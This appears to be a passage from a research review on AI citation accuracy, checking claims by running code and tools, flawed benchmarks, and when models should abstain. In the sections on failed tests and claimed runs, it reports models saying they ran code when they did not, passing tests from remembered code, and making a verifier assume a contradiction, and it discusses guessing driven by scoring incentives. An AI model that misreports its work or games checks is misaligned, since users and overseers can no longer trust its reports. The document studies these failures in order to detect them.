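Counting partial support changed the result most in the clinical audit. Zhang and colleagues gave models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. Claude Opus 5, released in mid-2026, attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. The quotations supported 97.7% of its claims at least in part, but only 37.1% in full. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy.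 The quotation included the recommendation for aspirin but not when to start it.

Much of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. When the judge model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. It found two outright contradictions among about 7,000 claims from all 14 models. Most failures were therefore quotations that covered only part of the claim, and a clinician would still have to open the guideline to check the rest. The conditions were favourable, since the questions came from the guidelines and every model received the same retrieved sections.

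GPT-5 Mini had the best result in the clinical audit, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported, but the worst fact-check score of any frontier model in Onweller and colleagues' web test. A model that quotes carefully from a few supplied sections may not do as well when it has to find its own sources and write a long report.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) also found many cases of partial support. It checked 4,649 genuine citations that three models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong paper.

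Results look much worse when auditors count whole answers instead of individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 medical audit by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50–90% of whole responses from seven models were not fully supported.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

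Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They set seven different limits on the number of tool calls (single requests to a tool, such as a web search).

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 passes the fact check | Claude Opus 4.6 passes the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
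| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The fact-check score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The average drop is about 42 percentage points, which the paper describes as about 42%.

Claude's score declines fairly steadily, while most of GPT-5.4's decline occurs between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150 calls. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, and the first row could be based on very few citations. A score of 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5, although larger samples can produce the same percentages. GPT-5.4's last score is also hard to reconcile with its 47.7% in the main test, where frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls.

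*DeepTRACE*, by contrast, found that GPT-5's deep research mode listed more sources per answer than its ordinary search mode (18.3 compared with 13.5) and that its citations were far more accurate. The two modes may differ in much more than the amount of searching, so the comparison can't show that more searching improves citations. It does suggest that long research reports don't have to have bad citations.

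Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model that has to combine more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from three open-source research systems that divide the work among several components, each run by a language model. The researchers compared each component's output with its input. In two of the systems, components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. In the third, Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. However, the systems used different models, and the mistakes included missing citations as well as invented facts.

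Information can also get lost as it passes between components. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced one component's notes with the original source text and told the report-writing component not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5%.

Reading more text from each source can improve a model's citations, at least when the amounts are small. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) gave a small model 63 research tasks and varied how much of each source it could read. Increasing this from 400 to 1,500 characters raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%, and a second, independent judge found a similar increase. An agent that opens 100 pages may have to shorten each one to fit them all in, which could make its citations worse. Onweller and colleagues don't report how much of each page their agents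 kept.

Another possibility is that longer searches lead to longer reports with more claims. This would lower the pass rate only if the extra claims had weaker support, perhaps because the model had already used its best evidence. That may have happened in Onweller and colleagues' test, but extra claims don't always bring worse citations. In Chaganti's test, cited claims per report rose slightly, from 19.2 to 20.7, while support improved. GPT-5's deep research mode wrote about four times as many statements as its search mode and still cited more accurately.

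Claims may also get harder to support as a model makes more tool calls. After two calls, it may have only the main facts to report, but after 100 it can add exact figures and comparisons, which a single page is less likely to support in full. Difficulty is a particular problem in studies that let models decide how much to search, because they may search more on harder questions. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources for popular papers and 64–66 for recent or little-cited ones. Onweller and colleagues set the limit on tool calls themselves, which avoids this problem if they used the same questions at every level.

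The test compares each model with itself, which rules out differences between models as the cause. But it can't show whether the cause is overload, harder claims or a judge that misses evidence far down a page. A better test would fix the claims in advance, add irrelevant pages to the model's input and count how often the model cited the wrong page.

More searching may improve a system's answers even if it makes the citations worse. In *SciExplore* (2026), a test of finding and combining scientific information, systems that searched more also answered more questions correctly.

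### Different sources for the same question

Someone who repeats a question may get different citations. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same queries about bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear to three search services every day for nine days. He measured the overlap between each pair of answers to the same query by dividing the number of websites that both cited by the number that at least one cited. If two answers each cite six websites and share three, the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33.

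The median overlap was 0.29–0.31 for Gemini, 0.33–0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, depending on the topic. Sielinski, of the company IQRush, also repeated the running gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours. The citations kept changing, even though few web pages could have changed in that time.

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes two studies of other services that found similar variation. In a 45-day study of four search engines, the overlap was 0.34–0.42, and repeats within a single day varied about as much. In a two-month comparison, the overlap in cited pages was 18% for Google's AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google results.

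*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) traced the variation in responses from Reddit Answers, which answers questions from Reddit posts, to the retrieval step. When a question was repeated, the system usually retrieved either the same posts or largely different ones. For smaller communities, it wrote nearly identical text 74.8% of the time when it retrieved the same posts, but only 0.01% of the time when it retrieved different ones.

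The answer itself can also change between runs. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated questions whose answers had to be positive, negative or mixed, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. For OpenAI's search product, the answers to 15–22% of queries changed category from one run to another.

These studies did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so they can't show how much a system's share of supported citations varies between runs. That share, measured over hundreds of citations, could stay steady even if the individual links changed. But *DeepTRACE* collected only one answer per question from each product, so its result for any single answer may not hold for the answer the next person gets.

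## Checking claims by running code and tools

Running a program checks a claim only when there is an earlier claim to compare the output with. When a model is asked how much a company's revenue grew, it may write a few lines of code and report the output. In that case the program produces the answer, and there is no earlier claim for it to check.

An execution check tests a claim the model has already drafted. If the draft gives a growth rate of 20%, the system can recompute the rate and compare the two. Programmers test software in the same way with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. A database query can test a figure that came from a table. The system can also test a sentence against written rules, for example to see whether an answer about parental leave agrees with company policy. This requires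 a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

### Programs that produce answers

The practice of answering by program goes back to Program of Thoughts and PAL (2022–23), in which the model writes a Python program for a numerical question and the computer does the arithmetic. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still decides what to calculate. In *CRAFTQA*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Program of Thoughts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It correctly answered 43.7% of numerical questions about tables and 51.0% of fact-checking questions.

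CRAFTQA plans the steps of an answer and writes code for each one. If its built-in functions can't do a step, another model call writes a new function. The system passes the code through a Python interpreter before running it, and regenerates invalid code up to a set number of attempts. This tests only whether the program is valid Python, and a valid program can still read the wrong column.

When a name in a CRAFTQA program doesn't exactly match the data, the lookup function picks the entry closest in meaning. This handles spelling variants well, but it could also return data for the wrong company if two have similar names, and the program would finish without an error message.

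### What deployed assistants run

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a sandbox, an isolated computer where Claude can write files and run commands. Each command sends back its printed output, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. The sandbox has no internet connection, so a program running there can't check revenue figures against online sources.

Google's version works in much the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API*, the system automatically returns the result to the model, with a label for success, failure or exceeding the 30-second limit. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* explains that a model can keep rewriting code that fails and trying again until it runs.

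The model usually decides whether to run code or call a tool. Anthropic lists large numbers, many steps and precise results as reasons for Claude to use code, but Claude answers simple arithmetic directly. A growth rate calculated from two round numbers probably counts as simple, so the faulty 20% might never be checked in the sandbox. A user can ask Claude to "run code to verify this", and OpenAI gives an example of a request that requires the model to call a tool.

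An application's developer receives the code and its results as separate items alongside the model's text. *Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, a Java reference page for OpenAI's tool, lists the code, outputs such as logs or images, and a status such as "completed" or "failed". Users see these items only if the developer displays them.

### What a successful run proves

A successful run proves only that the program gives this output on these inputs, not that the program answers the question asked or that the inputs are true.

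In one of Google Cloud's examples, the user asks for the 20th Fibonacci number and the nearest palindrome to it. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) The program prints 6765 and 6776, and the system labels the run a success. Some people start the sequence with 0 instead of 1, which makes the 20th number 4181. A program that counted that way would get the same label, because the label doesn't depend on what the user meant.

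The revenue example can fail in both ways. The company's reports give 80 million for 2023 and 100 million for 2025. Suppose they also give 90 million for 2024.

| Draft answer | Program | Output | Verdict on the draft | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | (100 − 80) / 80 | 25% | Contradicted | Yes |
| 20% | (100 − 80) / 100 | 20% | Supported | No, the program divides by the wrong year |
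| 11% | (100 − 90) / 90 | 11% | Supported | No, the model read the 2024 column |

A formula from the developer would avoid the error in the second row, but only for questions the developer has anticipated. Even a correct formula would not prevent the misreading in the last row, though an attribution check could catch it by comparing each input with the report.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

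Most checks run only after the model has finished its answer. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) tested a checker that runs while the model is still writing, in *Catch It Where It Happens*. It checks only equations, which a program can find and evaluate without a second language model.

After each new chunk of text, the checker searches for complete equations and splits chains such as a = b = c into pairs. It skips any equation with a single symbol on one side, since these usually define something. It also skips equations whose two sides contain different symbols, because many of those, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, are conditions to solve rather than claims that hold for every x.

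SymPy, a program for algebra, then calculates both sides. If the equation contains variables, the checker tries sample numbers. For (x + 1)² = x² + 1, setting x to 2 gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right, so the equation fails. An equation passes if its sides agree at every sampled value, although this does not prove that it is true.

When an equation fails the check, the system stops the model and deletes anything it wrote after the faulty line. It then adds a short note giving the two values that disagree, worded as if the model had noticed the mistake itself. The note doesn't contain the right answer. The model continues from there, and the system interrupts at most three times per question. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation in time, the model continues without interruption.

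Elimelech and colleagues tried this on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark they had built. Three fairly small open models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Correct with the checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
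| Answers interrupted at least once | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Processor time per check | 24.6 ms | 24.7 ms | 22.1 ms |

The checks ran alongside the model on an ordinary processor, and answers became only 6–7% longer. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved only some of the time without help. The checker adds no knowledge, so it is most useful when a model can solve a problem but sometimes makes mistakes along the way.

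Depending on the model, 22–72% of the wrong answers from the unchecked runs contained an equation that the checker would have flagged. The others had errors the checker can't evaluate, such as a mistake in prose or a misreading of the problem. With the checker on, 21–51% of the flagged wrong answers ended up correct. That range probably overstates the checker's effect, because a model that fails a problem once will sometimes solve it on a second attempt without the checker. The net gain in accuracy among flagged answers was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points.

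Elimelech and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, but their figures imply that at least roughly half of the answers the checker flagged were correct. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong. At most 72% of those wrong answers contained a flagged equation, so at most 27% of all answers were both wrong and flagged. The checker flagged 53–55% of all answers, so at least a quarter of all answers were flagged but correct.

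Some of those flags may mark real errors that the model later corrected. Others may be false alarms, since the checker tests each equation without reading the problem. For example, √(4x²) = 2x is true in a problem where x is positive, but it fails if the checker tries a negative number.

The checker would catch the revenue mistake if the model wrote (100 − 80) / 80 = 0.20, because the left side equals 0.25. It would pass (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.20, because the division is correct and the checker doesn't test whether the equation fits the question, which was about growth since 2023.

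### Comparing a database query with the question

AI business assistants often answer questions by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A query with the wrong filter can run without an error message and return a plausible but wrong number. *Talk Less, Verify More* (Sun, Cai and Kok, 2026) tested two ways of catching such mistakes.

One of them, Q\*, has a language model read the query without seeing the user's question and write the question the query would answer. The model then judges whether that question means the same thing as the user's. If a user asks for ascending order and the query sorts in descending order, the reconstructed question should show the difference. This checks whether the query matches the user's question, which running the query can't do, but it relies on a language model's judgment.

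The other, Feedback+, runs the query and returns the result or error message to the model that wrote the query, which then corrects it. Sun and colleagues compared both with a baseline in which a second model only scored each program. Spider and Bird are sets of database questions, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing Python.

| Test | Baseline | Q\* | Feedback+ |
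|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 44.3% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Bird | 10.3% | 12.3% | 15.0% |
| GSM8K | 29.0% | 22.0% | 41.0% |

The largest gap in the Spider results is about nine questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The mathematics results differ far more, with Feedback+ raising accuracy by 12 percentage points and Q\* lowering it by 7. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can match the overall meaning of a word problem and still get one of the steps wrong.

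In a separate test of the comparison step, GPT-3.5-turbo correctly judged whether two questions had the same meaning in 93.5% of 600 cases, so the weak point is probably the translation from code back into a question. Both methods also saved time because the model needed fewer rounds of revision. The whole Spider test took 29 hours with the baseline, 13.5 with Q\* and 18.5 with Feedback+.

CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the programs, and GPT-3.5-turbo is about as old. Current models write much better SQL, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a business assistant can do now. A newer model may also make fewer of the mistakes that either method catches.

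### Testing an answer against written rules

Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare an answer with an organisation's rules. The developer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into a set of logical rules, called a policy, and a list of variables. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, the developer gets a report that links each rule to the statements it came from and scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately.

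AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into logic, with her full-time status and 18 months' service as the premises and her eligibility as the claim.

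A solver then searches for values of the variables that fit the rules and the premises. The claim follows from the rules if it is true for all of those values, and contradicts them if it is false for all of them. The table lists the main findings, with examples based on the same rule.

| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
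| INVALID | The rules and premises contradict the claim | Full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | Full-time, service unknown, "you are eligible" |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contradict each other | The user claims to be both full-time and part-time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations disagree too much | Some models read "2 years" as 24 months, others as 2 |

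The system also reports input that is too complex or that it couldn't translate. If an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst individual finding.

These findings follow the rules literally. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells an employee with six months' service that she is eligible for leave. The finding would be SATISFIABLE because the rule only covers people with more than 12 months' service, though most readers would expect INVALID. The finding would be INVALID only if the policy had another rule stating that employees with shorter service are not eligible.

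AWS acknowledges that the language models can make mistakes in translation, which is the weak step, whereas the solver's result is mathematically sound if the translation is right. The system's confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning, and the developer sets a minimum. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the checker marks content that scores below this minimum as ambiguous and gives no definite verdict. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the models may all mistranslate a sentence in the same way.

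A VALID finding also covers only what the policy has variables for. In AWS's example, a student claims they can hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The solver also takes the premises as given, so it doesn't check whether the employee really works full-time. The application receives the findings and must then show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information, because the checks don't block anything themselves.

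AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which announced the product's general release, gives no test set, metric or error rate for the 99%. "Up to" also makes the figure a best result, not a typical one. If accuracy means the share of claims judged correctly, it depends heavily on which claims are tested. If 99 out of 100 claims are true, a checker that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors.

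The meaning of the 99% figure also depends on how AWS counted the ambiguous cases. If it left them out, the figure applies only to claims that received a definite verdict, and AWS could have raised it by setting a stricter confidence threshold and judging fewer claims. AWS also promises "provable assurance" in the announcement, but the proof covers only the solver's step. A company that wants to know the error rate for its own chatbot would have to measure it with its own rules and its customers' wording. It could start by using the product's feature for saving test questions with expected findings.

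### When the test is wrong

Code can fail a test because the test's author expected the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. Each problem gives a model a bug report from a public software project, then checks the model's fix with hidden tests taken from the project's own repair of the bug.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. The share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably much lower, since o3 could solve them reliably.

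In one case, the task was to make a program called pyreverse read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another case, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The problem description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

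A model can also pass a flawed test for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The company has an interest in the result because its models compete on these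 benchmarks.

Some of the faulty tests were too strict, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that check too little produce fewer failures.

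Tests of factual claims can have the same faults. If revenue rose 25%, a test that accepts only the exact text "25%" would wrongly reject "a quarter", while one that checks only whether revenue rose would wrongly accept "20%".

Formal verification avoids the problem of missing test cases, because a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input. But the specification may still leave out part of what the user asked for. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing 77 textbook algorithms together with proofs. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 43 programs that passed the Dafny verifier. A language model then judged whether each program implemented the requested algorithm, and accepted 31. For GPT-5.3 Codex, 18 programs passed the Lean verifier and the language model accepted 9.

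Some of the rejected programs contained a proof of a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Others made the verifier assume a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The judge can make mistakes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a successful proof was clearly not enough to show that a model had done what it was told.

### Claims to have run a test

A model can also claim to have run a test when it didn't, because it can produce a sentence like "I ran the code and got 25%" by predicting likely words without calling a tool. Claude similarly described doing a cosine calculation, but Anthropic's researchers could find no trace of it inside the model.

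Software records the model's commands and their results separately from its text, so the execution log can reveal false claims about a run. In Anthropic's system, each command and each result is a separate item in the response. If the answer mentions a run but the log contains no command, the run didn't happen in that sandbox. If the return code isn't 0, the command failed. If the printed output is 20% but the answer gives 25%, the model misreported the result. A program can make all these comparisons without a language model if it can find the number in the answer.

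When Claude calls one of the developer's own tools and the sandbox together, a real run can look unfinished in the log at first, because the sandbox's result arrives only in a later response. The log may also show a successful program that had nothing to do with the claim, because Claude's web search uses code to filter search results. A person or another program has to examine the code to establish what the run tested.

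Claude doesn't receive everything in the log. The software returns a file to the developer only if Claude saved it in a particular folder, but Claude doesn't get the list of returned files. It could therefore mistakenly tell a user that a report is ready to download when the file never left the sandbox. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude list the folder's contents in the same command that saves the file.

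## When a model should decline to answer

Abstention means withholding all or part of an answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. It is easy to confuse with other replies that don't fully answer the question. Suppose a user gives a chatbot the annual reports from the earlier example, which contain total revenue but nothing on overseas sales, and asks what share of the growth came from overseas. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways.

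| Reply | Kind of reply | What it claims about overseas sales |
|---|---|---|
| "The reports don't cover overseas sales, so I can't tell." | Abstention | Nothing |
| "Revenue grew 25%, but the reports don't show how much came from overseas." | Partial answer | Nothing |
| "Probably most of it." | Hedge | They produced most of the growth |
| "Do you mean outside the UK or outside Europe?" | Clarifying question | Nothing |
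| "I can't help with questions about investments." | Refusal under a safety rule | Nothing |
| "The company has no overseas sales." | Premise denial | They don't exist |

A partial answer contains an abstention because it gives one claim and withholds another. A hedge such as "probably most of it" is still an answer and can be wrong, so it isn't an abstention. Safety refusals don't come from ignorance, since a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison even though it could do so accurately. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, in which abstention depends on whether the model knows enough and refusal depends on whether the request is harmful.

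Premise denial is the most misleading of these replies because it sounds cautious but makes a factual claim. The company may have foreign sales that the reports don't mention. Likewise, a chatbot that has never come across a minor painter should say so rather than tell the user that no such painter existed.

Graders also have to distinguish between these kinds of reply. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a language model to label each reply "unanswerable", "abstain" or "answer". The "unanswerable" label covers any reply that says there is too little information, even if the question has an answer. If the question asks what percentage of a company's sales are overseas, "The company has no overseas sales" should count as an answer under this scheme. A cruder grader that checked only whether a percentage was missing would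 reward it as an abstention.

### Reasons to abstain

Some questions have no known answer, such as what a company's revenue will be in 2035. Others have answers that the model lacks but a search might find, such as an obscure birthday or anything that happened after its training ended. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* tests both kinds, whereas the older SelfAware test covers only questions that are unanswerable in principle.

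The question may also rest on a false premise, such as "Why did the company close its Paris office?" when the company never had one. If the chatbot has evidence that the premise is false, it should correct the user. Otherwise it should say it can't confirm that the office existed.

Some questions are underspecified. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A clarifying question is more useful here than "I don't know", because the user can supply the missing detail.

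Finally, the system may lack evidence for an answer that exists. The overseas share is an example if the company has the figure but left it out of its reports. Researchers can create such cases by removing a document the model needs, as in the MuSiQue questions that Nguyen and colleagues used.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A model is rarely certain, so it needs a rule for when to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

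p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering, (p − t)/(1 − t), is positive only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints it as 2.) The expected score is then 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

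The confidence threshold t should be higher when an error would do more harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a weight limit for a lift. Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

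The rule can reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the earlier example, one version of a system got 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and a more cautious version got 55 right and 5 wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 60 − 60 = 0 and the cautious one scores 55 − 15 = 40.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models don't penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why false answers persist after the later stages of training, which could in principle remove them. On a test graded only right or wrong, an abstention scores zero, while any answer that might be right has a positive expected score. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Because developers choose and tune models by these scores, they favour models that guess.

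Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They doubt that new hallucination tests would help much, because existing benchmarks would outnumber them. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing useful.

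"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers and told test-takers so. If benchmarks don't state their penalties, a model has to compromise between them, because a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. If each question states the penalty, the same model can guess when wrong answers lose no marks and decline when it is too unsure to risk losing them.

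### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, point out that this is vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it sets no threshold for declining to answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, but doesn't set a threshold either.

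For their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave four models from 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tried an agreement check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table converts their scores into answer rates and precision. The scores are rounded, so the percentages could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Answer rate | Precision | Answer rate with check | Precision with check |
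|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than the others but almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions. When the researchers told it always to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If it then answered everything and its other answers stayed the same, it got about 27% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to attempt. Under the answering rule, its decision to decline was sensible for any threshold above about 27%.

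AA-Omniscience, an independent test by the company Artificial Analysis, seems to divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. On SimpleQA this would give a rate of about 97% for Gemini and 48% for Claude, although Gemini had the higher precision. A lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the answers a user receives are more often right.

The agreement check cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but it also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the questions came with their scoring rules, the version with the check did better for all four models at every penalty, including zero.

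Stating the penalty in the question also changed the models' behaviour, even without any check. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

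### Ignorance, incentives and the decision to answer

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis doesn't separate these causes experimentally. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. A model is about equally able to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to the earlier argument, not a correction.

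Some evidence suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain but don't use it. Nguyen and colleagues studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each wrote its first word. They measured the margin between the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin favoured answering more for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

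One study traced the decision of whether to answer to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in the earlier layers build up a tendency to answer, and later ones counteract it too weakly. A small classifier trained on these components' signals made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, and wrongly withheld answers less than half as often.

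*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap in models' stated confidence. As the penalty for errors rose, the models' stated confidence in their answers stayed about the same, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right. But the models failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice, and they would have scored better by applying the answering rule to their stated confidence.

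*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that fairer scoring will leave some overconfidence if developers also reward models for approval. If a model is 70% sure, reporting 72% barely lowers its score for accurate confidence but may please the people rating it. According to the paper, better training data can't remove this incentive, so developers would have to change the system, for example by separating the two goals.

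Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real questions, so a model that follows stated penalties on a test could still guess in ordinary use. They show that guessing raises scores on current benchmarks, but they don't measure how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from developers optimizing for those scores.

### Thresholds outside the model

A developer can let the model answer every question and withhold answers whose confidence score falls below a threshold, instead of relying on the model to decline. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, a confidence level it states, agreement between several sampled answers, or a small classifier applied to the model's internal signals. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, increases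 the share of given answers that are correct.

A confidence score can guide abstention even if it isn't a true probability. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good abstention. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model that gives its right answers 20% confidence and its wrong ones 10% is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 15% separates them perfectly. A developer who applied the answering rule to the second model's scores with t = 0.75 would withhold every answer, so thresholds need testing on real questions.

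The alternative is to train the model to decline. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at the same answer rate. In its example of why this matters, one model attempts only 5% of questions with 99% precision, while another attempts 80% with 90% precision. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

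The main comparison used TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL-trained models withheld would have been wrong without the training. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold based on word probabilities and 84.6% for one based on whether several sampled answers had the same meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers rather than better choices about when to decline.

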